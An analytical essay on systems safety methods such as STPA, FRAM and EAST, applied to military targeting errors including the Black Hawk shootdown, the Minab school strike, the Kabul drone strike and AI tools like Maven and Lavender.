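Some of the branches missing from a fault tree involve no failure. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes rental cars that were stranded on Washington state ferries even though the cars, their anti-theft devices and the ferries all worked as designed. The rental company had installed the devices to disable a car if it moved while its engine was off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and tow trucks had to remove the cars.

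Leveson and Thomas argue that studying each part's failures separately and combining the results works only if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone and there are no feedback loops or indirect influences between them. Those assumptions suited older electromechanical equipment but often don't hold for software and people.

Their alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. In this view, an accident happens when nobody enforces a limit on what the system may do, whether a part broke or working parts combined badly. The model still includes chains of failures, so the dispute is over whether chains are enough. In its preface to Hollnagel's *An Application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to Risk Assessment* (2013), the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority gives another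 reason to doubt that they are: accidents can also grow out of ordinary variation in how people work.

### STPA on a site that has changed

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses STAMP to look for hazards before an accident. Suppose the target database records a building as a barracks, but the army left last year and the building is now a clinic.

The analysis starts with the losses that the people concerned want to prevent, here the death or injury of civilians. A hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as "the strike list contains a site in civilian use". "An analyst misread the image" would not qualify, because it names one cause and could distract from others. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the strike list must not contain such a site. A second constraint requires the staff to find and remove any such site that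 does get onto the list before anyone acts on it.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands run down and feedback runs up. Every controller, whether a person or a program, has a way of choosing actions and a "process model", its current picture of the world. Part of the clinic's control structure might look like this.

| Controller | Action | Assumption behind the action | Feedback |
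|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Approves the strike list | Every site on it is still military | The planning staff's briefing |
| Planning staff | Add sites to the list | The database entries are current | The entries and their "validated" dates |
| Database manager | Changes or validates entries | Reports show how each building is used now | Image analysts' reports |
| Scheduling software | Decides how often to photograph each site | Sites with few military vehicles need less watching | A detector's vehicle counts |

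Drawing the structure can be enough to expose a flaw. Here, the image analysts may see patients arriving but cannot change the entry, and the manager who can change it does not look at the images.

In the third step, the analyst asks when each control action would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action and say no others are possible.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
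| Not taking the action | The manager leaves the entry unchanged when the building has become a clinic |
| Taking it | The planning staff add the building to the strike list when it is a clinic |
| Taking it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The manager corrects the entry after the staff have copied the list |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The software ends a series of daily images before the clinic's first opening day |

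Each example has to describe the real situation, "when it is a clinic", and not somebody's belief about it. A planner's mistaken belief that the building is a barracks would explain the action, so it belongs in the last step, which looks for causal scenarios. These show why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why nobody carries out a safe one properly. Four possibilities are:

- The detector correctly counts no military vehicles at the empty barracks, and the scheduling software therefore photographs the site less often. The army's departure has reduced the coverage that would have revealed the clinic.
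- The manager's team checks every site's coordinates once a year and marks the entry "validated". The planning staff think this means that someone has confirmed what the building is used for.
- An analyst reports the clinic, and another team adds it to the no-strike list under its new name. The strike list uses the old site number. Software compares the site numbers on the two lists and correctly reports no match.
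- The manager corrects the entry within an hour, but the planning staff are using a copy that they downloaded in case the network went down.

A fault tree of component failures would probably omit all four, because every component works as designed. An analyst who had already thought of them could add them as branches, so the methods differ less in what their diagrams can show than in the questions they prompt. STPA requires the analyst to ask, for every action, what the controller needs to know and how it would learn of any change. An analyst using it could still miss the loop between vehicle counts and photographs.

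Defence organisations have used the approach on real systems. *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* (Pereira, Lee and Howard, 2006) applied it to the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, which joins elements that were developed independently. Studying each element alone would not reliably show how they behave once connected.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

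On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The helicopters belonged to an operation that protected Kurdish refugees, and the fighters were patrolling its no-fly zone. Both flights were under the control of an AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracks and directs other aircraft. The weather was clear. Two years of investigations identified more than 130 mistakes but no single cause. Leveson, Allen and Storey reanalyzed the evidence with STAMP in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*.

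The helicopters entered the zone first, checked in with the AWACS and landed at Zakhu, the Army's forward headquarters. Half an hour later they reported that they were leaving for Irbil, a town deep in the zone. As they flew into the mountains, the AWACS lost their radar and transponder signals. Its computer kept moving their track across the display at the last known speed and direction, but the H marking it as a helicopter disappeared.

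The F-15s entered at about that time to check the zone for hostile aircraft. Two minutes later, the lead pilot's radar detected a slow, low-flying target. The pilot sent an electronic query, and the target did not return the code that friendly aircraft in the zone should have been using. A query in another mode showed the correct symbol for one second and then a negative result for four or five. The AWACS crew first said they had no radar contact at that position. When the pilot called again, a controller confirmed a contact but did not say that it might be friendly.

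The lead pilot then flew past for a look, checked a book of aircraft silhouettes and identified the helicopters as Hinds, a Russian type flown by Iraq. Asked to confirm, the second pilot answered "tally two", which the lead pilot took as agreement. The second pilot later testified that it meant only that two helicopters were in sight. Each F-15 destroyed one helicopter.

Described as a chain of events, the accident seems to have been caused by careless pilots and a silent AWACS crew. Leveson and colleagues agree that both made serious mistakes. The lead pilot did not make a second pass, report the unidentified aircraft to the AWACS officer responsible for controlling engagements, or wait for that officer's approval. But the researchers also ask why so many people misunderstood the situation.

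| Who | Mistaken belief | Why it seemed right |
|---|---|---|
| F-15 pilots | No friendly helicopters were in the zone | Briefings said so, and nobody had told them that helicopters could enter before the fighters |
| Black Hawk pilots | They could keep the transponder code they had used over Turkey | They did not know that the zone had its own code |
| AWACS controller handling the helicopters | They were still near the edge of the zone | They usually stayed there, and the controller did not recognise the code word for their destination |
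| Commander of the task force | All the fighter pilots received the helicopters' schedules | The F-16 squadron that the commander flew with did, because its leader had made a special effort to get them |

Some safety measures worked against each other. The fighters had new radios that resisted jamming, but the helicopters did not. To keep the helicopters in contact, their commanders let them stay on the radio frequency used for the journey to the zone. The F-15 pilots had orders to switch off the anti-jamming mode when talking to a list of aircraft without the new radios, but the list left out Black Hawks. The crews therefore could not have spoken to each other even on the same frequency.

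The missing H had a similar history. The AWACS crew's senior director, who was later court-martialled, testified that the crew removed the symbol because they no longer knew where the helicopters were. Commanders on the ground also saw the display live, and the crew did not want to send them an inaccurate position. This explanation may have been self-serving, but it describes a real difficulty, because a screen with no symbol looks the same whether the helicopters have landed, flown behind a mountain or never existed. Another officer had tried to ask about the lost symbol by putting an arrow on the director's screen, but the arrow disappeared automatically after 60 seconds.

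The explanation an organisation accepts affects what it would repair. Scott Snook, who wrote a book about the accident, thought a broken computer terminal interfered with communication between the controller handling the helicopters and the one responsible for the zone. Leveson and colleagues reply that the first controller normally kept control of helicopters even when the two sat side by side. This shortcut saved two handovers on a short visit and was harmless while helicopters stayed near the edge of the zone. Because the practice was routine, repairing the terminal would not have led the first controller to hand over a flight to Irbil.

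The checks that failed were also less independent than they looked. The Army and Air Force chains of command joined only near the top of the operation, and the post responsible for coordinating them had disappeared in a reorganisation. This lack of coordination affected the radio instructions and the schedules. Even the pictures used to train the F-15 pilots came from the Army, which had photographed its helicopters from the ground and without the extra fuel tanks they carried on this mission. A calculation that treated the briefing, the radio and the visual check as independent would have greatly overstated the protection they gave.

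This analysis still relies on hindsight and on facts that others had collected, and the pilots' accounts changed within a week as they faced possible charges. It shows that STAMP can organise the facts of a complicated accident, not that it would have predicted one. But the helicopter crews had given warning six months earlier, when they complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto them and that they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighter pilots. The Black Hawks got new radios after the shootdown.

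McCarthy's MIT thesis, supervised by Leveson, applied STAMP to another friendly-fire incident, this one involving ground-based missiles. It too found weaknesses in control and looked for the reasons behind people's decisions instead of assigning blame.

### FRAM: when normal work adds up badly

Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for shortcuts like the AWACS crew's. Its first principle, according to Hollnagel and Clay-Williams in *Modelling complex socio-technical systems*, is that successful and unsuccessful work happen in essentially the same way. People constantly adjust to late information and short deadlines, and these adjustments are usually why the work gets done. FRAM analysts therefore study ordinary days as well as accidents.

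The analyst lists the functions that the work consists of and describes each under six headings. For "review the barracks entry", they might be:

- Input: the planning staff's request, which starts the review.
- Output: a reviewed entry.
- Precondition: an image less than a month old.
- Resource: an analyst with two free hours.
- Control: the staff's guide to reviewing entries.
- Time: before the strike list closes on Friday.

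Functions form a network in which one function's output becomes another's input, precondition or resource. The analyst then asks how each function normally varies and what happens if several vary at once. Suppose cloud delays the image until Friday morning. With 20 minutes left, the reviewer checks the building's position and puts off checking its use until Monday. The planning staff, who normally receive complete reviews, see the tick and close the list. On most Fridays any one of these adjustments would do no harm, but together they leave the clinic on the list, an effect known in FRAM as functional resonance.

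The thesis *Functional Modeling of Constraint Management in Aviation Safety and Command and Control* applied the method to an aviation incident, an accident and a proposal to automate part of air traffic control, using observations, interviews and experimental data for the proposal. To study one such tool, a warning that an aircraft is flying too low, analysts added the warning's functions to an existing FRAM model of controllers' work and went through two scenarios, looking for unexpected combinations. A staff would need to do something similar before giving its intelligence analysts a new detector, because the detector also changes the tasks around it.

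FRAM gives the analyst less specific guidance than STPA, which sets out four types of unsafe action. In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel (2018) advises against using the method without knowing the theory behind it and says users also need practical experience. Few intelligence staffs are likely to have someone with both.

### Breaking links one at a time

Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) describes a system as three networks: who communicates with whom, which tasks depend on which, and how pieces of information are related. In the "broken links" version of EAST, the analyst removes a link between two people or tasks and asks what would happen if each piece of information it carries did not arrive. Stanton and Harvey developed this version in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems* because they see most accidents as failures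 to pass on information and find "human error" an unhelpful label.

The researchers tried the method on a Royal Navy exercise in which Hawk jets imitate sea-skimming missiles so that ships' gunners and radar operators can practise. The jets have no radar altimeter, which would measure their height above the water accurately, and one struck the sea in 2000. The researchers drew seven "agents", including the pilot, the frigate and the sea itself, with 19 links between them, and ten tasks with 12 links. Breaking these 31 links in the diagrams produced 137 risks. Sixteen came from the two links between the pilot and the "duty holder", the person accountable for the risk to life. For example, if pilots do not report near misses, the duty holder cannot take them into account. The researchers' expert said that pilots did differ in what they counted as a near miss.

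The most useful finding was that a measure to protect the pilots made training less realistic for the frigate's crew. The Navy had raised the minimum flying height, but a jet imitates a missile less closely when it flies higher. The crew would therefore be at greater risk in a real attack. An assessment of the aircraft alone would have recorded only the improvement in pilot safety. Stanton, Allison and Harvey (2019) later examined the same activity with STPA and recommended ways to make it safer.

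The networks came from interviews with a single expert, supplemented by official documents, rather than from recorded communications. Stanton and Harvey acknowledge that they lost some detail this way and that nobody can know whether such a network is complete. Breaking one link at a time can also miss a weakness. If both an image analyst and a health ministry report the clinic, the database manager still learns about it if one link fails, but not if both do. Testing every pair of 31 links would mean 465 combinations, before counting the separate pieces of information each link carries. Stanton and Harvey leave multiple breaks to future work.

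The method has a more basic limit for interpretive errors. It tests what happens when information does not arrive, but a wrong label often arrives promptly and in full. To find the consequences of a wrong label such as "barracks", the analyst would have to keep the link and change the message it carries.

### Human and machine decision loops

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method that covers wrong messages as well as missing ones. The method builds on earlier diagrams that show a person and a machine each running a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. An error can cross from one loop to the other wherever one side observes the other's output.

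The analyst draws the two loops, marks these crossing points and works through a general list of failures at each one. For information going from machine to person, the list covers accuracy, bias, variability, stability, uncertainty and robustness. Variability means the same input produces different outputs, while instability means a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. Other questions cover whether people will use the output as its designer intended, use it for something else or ignore it. The analyst then makes each failure specific to the application and traces its causes and effects.

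The worked example is an imaginary air traffic control system. A real incident in December 2023 inspired it, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it declared a fuel emergency. In the example, an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, and an AI system recommends a place for it in the landing sequence. The controller can accept the recommendation or use another plan.

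Larwood and colleagues examine what can go wrong when the controller reads the recommendation. It may keep changing, or be too hard to understand in the time available. Unfamiliar data and a sequence that changes with every small update can cause the second problem. The controller may then start to ignore the system, or follow its recommendations without understanding them. A fault tree with only "wrong recommendation" at the bottom would miss these problems, because the controller could lose time even if every recommendation were correct.

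Some parts of a system amplify a failure and others damp it. Suppose a display labels a site "military" whenever the estimated probability is above 50%. Estimates of 49%, 52% and 48% would make the label flicker. Engineers could prevent this by having the label switch to "military" only above 60% and switch back only below 40%. But if evidence of the clinic then lowers the probability from 95% to 45%, the display will still show "military". The change that stops the flickering also keeps an outdated label on the display for longer, which is a good reason to trace the effects of a proposed remedy as carefully as those of the original failure.

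The method is at an early stage. Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for the tracing, and the example shows how the analysis works but does not test whether it finds the failures that matter. They intend the analysis to supplement established safety and human-factors methods.

### How good are the results?

Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, write that in every comparison it found all the causal scenarios that traditional methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method, so independent tests deserve more weight.

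A longer list of risks is not necessarily better, because it may include more false alarms. McCormack, Read and Hulme therefore counted both hits and false alarms against a benchmark analysis in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*. They compared STPA, FRAM, EAST's broken links and Net-HARMS, another systems method for assessing risk. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest rate of false alarms and the best overall agreement with the benchmark. But a different analyst applied each method, so STPA's result may be due to the analyst rather than the method. The task was also a hypothetical case of hazardous manual work, which is very different from checking a target database.

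When analysts repeated an assessment with STPA, broken links or Net-HARMS, their results agreed only weakly to moderately with their earlier ones and with a benchmark. Findings are similar for methods that explain accidents after the event. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, found no meaningful difference in consistency between three of them, including one based on STAMP. In a companion study, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme and colleagues concluded that such methods need more testing before people can use them with confidence. Salmon, in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, counts among the field's long-standing problems a lack of evidence on reliability and validity and a shortage of methods that predict behaviour.

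Results also vary between analysts when they use methods other than systems methods. Siddique (2026) notes in *The Competence Shadow* that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees of the same system. This variation is a reason to use more than one analyst. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode found that Net-HARMS achieved high validity when they pooled several people's results. For the clinic, an image analyst might think of the falling number of photographs, and a database manager might think of the two meanings of "validated".

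STPA leaves out probabilities partly by design. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random as a valve might, and they designed STPA to consider the worst case. They suggest ranking findings by the losses they could lead to. That helps little when most findings on a long list lead to the same loss and staff have time to fix only five. Fault tree and Bayesian network calculations can help staff choose among them once a systems method has supplied the missing branches, so the two approaches are more compatible than some of their supporters suggest.

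A more practical objection is that systems methods take time. Stanton and Harvey cite research in which practitioners gave lack of time as a barrier to systems analysis. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, acknowledges that newcomers can get stuck when they reach the causal scenarios, and proposes a more formal procedure to guide them. Language models can draft an analysis quickly, but Siddique cites a study in which an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions written by ChatGPT-4, now an old model.

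Newer models may need fewer corrections, but hazards missing from a machine-written draft would still be harder to notice than mistakes in it. Siddique estimates, from theory rather than an experiment, that engineers spend 60 to 70% of their effort checking what the draft contains. In one arrangement the paper considers, people complete their own analysis first and then ask the model to find gaps. This saves less time, but a reviewer who has already asked how the manager would learn about the clinic is more likely to notice if that question is missing from the model's draft.

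## What has happened in real operations?

A real error in Minab, a city in southern Iran, closely resembled the invented case of the clinic that stayed in a target database as a barracks. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US target database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

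The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Bloomberg reporters have done much of the work of finding out what went wrong, in two articles that the Los Angeles Times also carried, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (June 2026) and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (September 2026). Both rely on anonymous officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry.

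### From compound to school

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | The building stands inside the compound's guarded perimeter | Satellite image |
| October 2016 | New walls separate it from the compound, with new gates to the outside | Satellite image |
| 2017–2018 | Bright paint, play markings and a football pitch are visible | Satellite images |
| 2019 | A US analyst notes changes at the site in a tool with no link to the target database | Anonymous officials |
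| After 2019 | Staff review the building several more times, but nobody updates the database | Anonymous officials |
| February 2026 | The site enters Maven as an IRGC facility and becomes a recommended target for the first day | Anonymous officials |
| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school after 10:23, and at about 10:45 by Iranian accounts | Satellite images, videos, Iranian officials |

Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives the date of the walls. A teachers' representative outside Iran, relaying information from others, also told Amnesty that the building had once been the compound's command headquarters. If so, the database entry was originally correct, and an analyst who compared the roof with an old picture would have found a match. The signs of change were in the walls, gates and painted yard around the building.

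Old imagery explains less than it first seems to. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used pictures that nobody had updated for seven years. Such pictures would date from about 2019, when the walls had stood for more than two years and the play markings were already visible. Yet The Free Press Journal's account of the September investigation says the pictures did not show the school. They may have been older than reported, or too coarse. The yard may also have been visible without anyone asking what it was for, in which case a newer picture might not have helped.

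Experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The US State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. If the experts are right about the aim point, the missiles worked and the error lay in what people believed about the building.

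Casualty counts differ. The Iranian authorities reported 168 dead. Their judiciary's news agency said at least 110 were schoolchildren, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. Amnesty could not corroborate the toll because it had no access to the country and the internet there was down. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead in June, then more than 150 in September, including at least 123 children. The UN experts counted at least 178 civilians killed in two strikes that day. Subtracting the 22 killed in the other strike, at Lamerd, leaves at least 156 for Minab. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign, denies responsibility for Lamerd.

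### MIDB, MARS and target vetting

The 2019 remark went no further because of where the analyst wrote it. The official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering changes by hand. According to people familiar with them, at least two systems in which analysts record remarks about imagery have historically not been connected to the MIDB. An analyst can therefore record that a site has changed without anyone correcting its MIDB entry.

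A missing link does not as easily explain why the later reviews missed the error, because each one gave someone a new chance to correct the entry. In their published accounts, the officials do not explain what the reviewers were looking for. The reviewers may have confirmed only the entry's coordinates, as the team in the clinic example did.

MIDB also supplies both the target lists and the no-strike lists. If it classes a school as a naval facility, the school can appear on the target list and will be missing from the no-strike list. Comparing the two lists would then reveal no conflict, so the comparison is not a safeguard against errors in the record both lists come from.

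The Pentagon has known about the database's weaknesses for years. The Government Accountability Office wrote in 2020 that MIDB had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is meant to automate more of the updating but is years behind schedule, and both systems are now in use. Targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, after the Minab strike, still lists MIDB as the authoritative source and urges staffs not to depend on local databases.

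Keeping such a database current takes a lot of work. In the mid-2010s, some entries for places where the United States had little combat experience, such as Syria, were 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts to update them by hand. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, updating the critical entries among several thousand outdated targets took more than a year. A staff that discovers the problem in the last week before a war does not have time to do the same for a whole country.

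Target vetting is supposed to find the entries that matter before it is too late. Officials check whether the intelligence about a site is accurate, looking at new imagery and any disagreement about what the site is. In a separate step, validation, they check whether attacking the site would serve the operation's aims and be lawful. Under the doctrine, vetting is optional, and the commander may start it. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a planned campaign.

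Centcom vetted targets before the war, according to the June Los Angeles Times article. But a vetting officer who searched only MIDB would have found no recorded disagreement about this site, because the analyst's doubts were in another system.

### A short schedule and a trusted system

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that this demand shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff had needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. Faster list-making need not reduce accuracy if staff spend the saved hours checking the sites, but by the officials' account the deadline took that time away.

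Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's own team had gone from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Their review was routine but not mandatory, and according to the Los Angeles Times investigation from September, it is unclear whether one would have raised questions. It might well have, because these teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, and someone who starts from a map of schools has a source other than MIDB. Successive reviews by intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders add much less protection if they all accept the same MIDB entry.

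The officials said some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. If the account is accurate, this was automation bias by omission, and the software may never have checked for such problems.

A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said users often form their own idea of what a tool does. Palantir has since added checks of the underlying intelligence to Maven.

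No public evidence contradicts Palantir on the narrow point. Even the officials who criticised reliance on Maven did not report that it malfunctioned or that a detector mistook the school for a naval building. The wrong label came from the database. The software is still relevant, because showing an old entry on the same map as live data can make the entry look current. Only the full report could settle whether Maven displayed the age of this entry and whether anyone looked.

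Bloomberg's officials described staff who waited for a warning that did not come, but CNN's sources gave a different account. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, they said senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. Both accounts could be true of different people. It matters which failure did more damage, because missing warnings call for better alerts, while ignored warnings call for someone with the authority to stop a target. The sources may also have reasons to prefer an explanation that blames another office or a contractor.

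The investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the inquiry was continuing. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force the report's release. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by early December.

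### Kabul, August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in the courtyard of a house in Kabul. The strike led the Pentagon to build up its civilian-harm teams. It did not result from an old database, and no machine error was reported. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans, and American forces expected another attack.

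Intelligence reports had mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Drone crews and analysts followed one for about eight hours, from a place they associated with Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was running errands for the American aid organisation he worked for. The crews and analysts thought the containers he loaded into the car held explosives. The New York Times later used security-camera footage to show that the containers probably held water. Officials at first cited a second explosion after the strike as proof of a bomb, but a gas or fuel tank was a more likely cause.

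Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias, poor communication and errors in carrying it out. He found no violation of the law. The video showed a child at the house about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time.

Confirmation bias can badly distort an assessment over eight hours of surveillance. Suppose a city has 10,000 white Corollas, one of which carries a bomb, and that visiting a suspect address makes a car 100 times as likely to be the one with the bomb. The chance that a car seen there carries the bomb is then about 1%. The driver next does seven ordinary things, such as stopping at an office or loading a container. If the watchers treat each of these as twice as likely for a bomber as for anyone else, their estimate rises to 56%. If an aid worker would do them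 just as often as a bomber, the estimate should have stayed at about 1%.

The errors in Kabul and Minab were nearly opposite. The people watching in Kabul had hours of live video and read too much into it. At Minab, nobody challenged an old record, although people had noticed the evidence against it. Removing software would not have prevented the Kabul error, and a simple automated search might have helped, for instance by showing that one of Ahmadi's stops was an aid organisation's office. But software that matched every white Corolla to the intelligence report could have made the case against Ahmadi look stronger.

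### The argument that machines improve accuracy

The best starting point for the military's case is that human error was common in targeting long before Maven. People misread the video in Uruzgan and Kabul, and Devitt and colleagues analyzed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm and attributed the vast majority to human error. A system that lets one person compare drone video, radar and old reports might reveal conflicts between them that nobody would see while moving between separate screens.

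The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, defended the use of AI by saying that it helps staff get through vast amounts of information quickly and that people have the final say over what to attack. His defence is more about speed and authority than accuracy. A Palantir spokesperson went further, telling journalists that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians and helps US forces win wars in a "responsible, precise" way.

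Some evidence supports the argument. Palantir added checks after Minab, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts hope that comparing entries with public sources such as Google Maps would catch more, which seems realistic for a school that operated openly. But judging the checks also requires knowing how many wrong entries they missed and how many correct ones they flagged. The incidents of human error don't allow a fair comparison either, because nobody has published a matching set for machine-assisted decisions.

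### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm from military action, has tried to compare outcomes in Somalia before and after Maven's detectors arrived, which Katrina Manson's book dates to December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars edition of an investigation that also ran in The Intercept, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The counts below come from a blog's summary of the study, *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

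| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Killed per strike (minimum) | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 |

The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, because 153 strikes at the earlier rate of deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 reflect a rise in deaths per strike.

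Even that smaller rise could be due to chance. It is a rise from about nine of the 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of the 153 (one in five). If the underlying rate had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in four. A few strikes with many victims can also considerably change the number of deaths per strike.

The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. For most of the Obama years, US forces could target suspected members of al-Shabaab, the main insurgent group, only if they posed a threat to the United States, and only with near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. After the change, they could target anyone judged to be a member, with less coordination between agencies, as The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains. Shabibi acknowledges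 these changes, and also that strikes were approved lower down the chain of command and that the military used more private contractors.

The new rules came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes roughly 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones. Comparing only those nine months with the period after December 2017 would remove part of the problem, but it would leave few strikes to compare. It would be better to compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Only the Pentagon could do this, because it rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

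Adjusting for tempo is also difficult because one of Maven's purposes is to find more targets faster, so the software may have caused some of the additional strikes. Judging whether Maven made each decision more accurate requires comparing rates per strike, but judging whether it led to more civilian deaths requires including the extra strikes. The Somalia figures are not enough to answer either question. They would be consistent even with software that improved identification while looser rules did more harm.

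The counts come from open sources. For Airwars' Somalia database, The Intercept (2020) lists official statements, news reports, photographs, videos, social media and military documents that journalists obtained under freedom-of-information law. Such a record can miss deaths in areas that reporters cannot reach and include false allegations. Somaliland Current's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* quotes General Stephen Townsend, who later commanded US forces in Africa, as writing in 2017 that Airwars' assertions were often unsupported by fact. Townsend was then defending the campaign in Iraq and Syria. For the Somalia comparison, a constant undercount would matter less than a change in coverage, since better reporting after 2017 could make harm appear to rise.

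Official counts can miss wrong identifications if the same loose standard is used to choose targets and to classify the dead. Experts told The Intercept (2019) that relaxed targeting standards might be one reason civilians are killed in strikes and then recorded as combatants.

According to Manson's book, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

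### Barisha: a correct detection

A detector can work as intended and still contribute to harm. On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha in north-western Syria. Most American surveillance focused on the compound. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

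The vehicle carried three men. One of them, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Barakat lost an arm, and his two friends died. The US military rejected the claim that it had harmed civilians. NPR's reporting prompted a second Pentagon review, but the Pentagon never released the results.

If Barakat's account is true, the detector correctly found a vehicle, and an accuracy test would count this as a success. The mistake came when people then judged the vehicle to be a threat. Without Maven, they might not have noticed it. Noticing it could have saved soldiers' lives if it had carried fighters, so the case is not an argument for worse detectors. But detection rates do not measure the accuracy of the decisions that follow, and better detection gives people more chances to misjudge what they see.

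### Lavender and the 10% figure

The most widely quoted error rate for a military AI system comes from an April 2024 article by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call. The article described Lavender as a system for marking people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people. They said the Israeli army approved its output for wide use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found about 90% of the marks correct.

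The 10% is therefore the share of marked people who did not belong to the groups, not the share of Gaza's population that Lavender marked wrongly or the share of strikes that hit the wrong person. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 marked people would be non-members. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13% from sampling error alone, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people. The rate would also change whenever staff adjusted the threshold, which the officers said they did.

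A sample check is limited by what the checkers know. If they confirmed membership from the same phone records that Lavender used, they would have repeated some of its mistakes, and the real error rate would be higher than the check showed. A good check would need evidence that Lavender had not used. It would also need a definition of membership, because a municipal worker who reports to a Hamas official may count as a member under one definition but not another.

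In a statement published by The Guardian, the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. But one of the officers described a check that took about 20 seconds per person and mainly confirmed that the target was a man. Such a check would miss almost all the men Lavender had marked wrongly.

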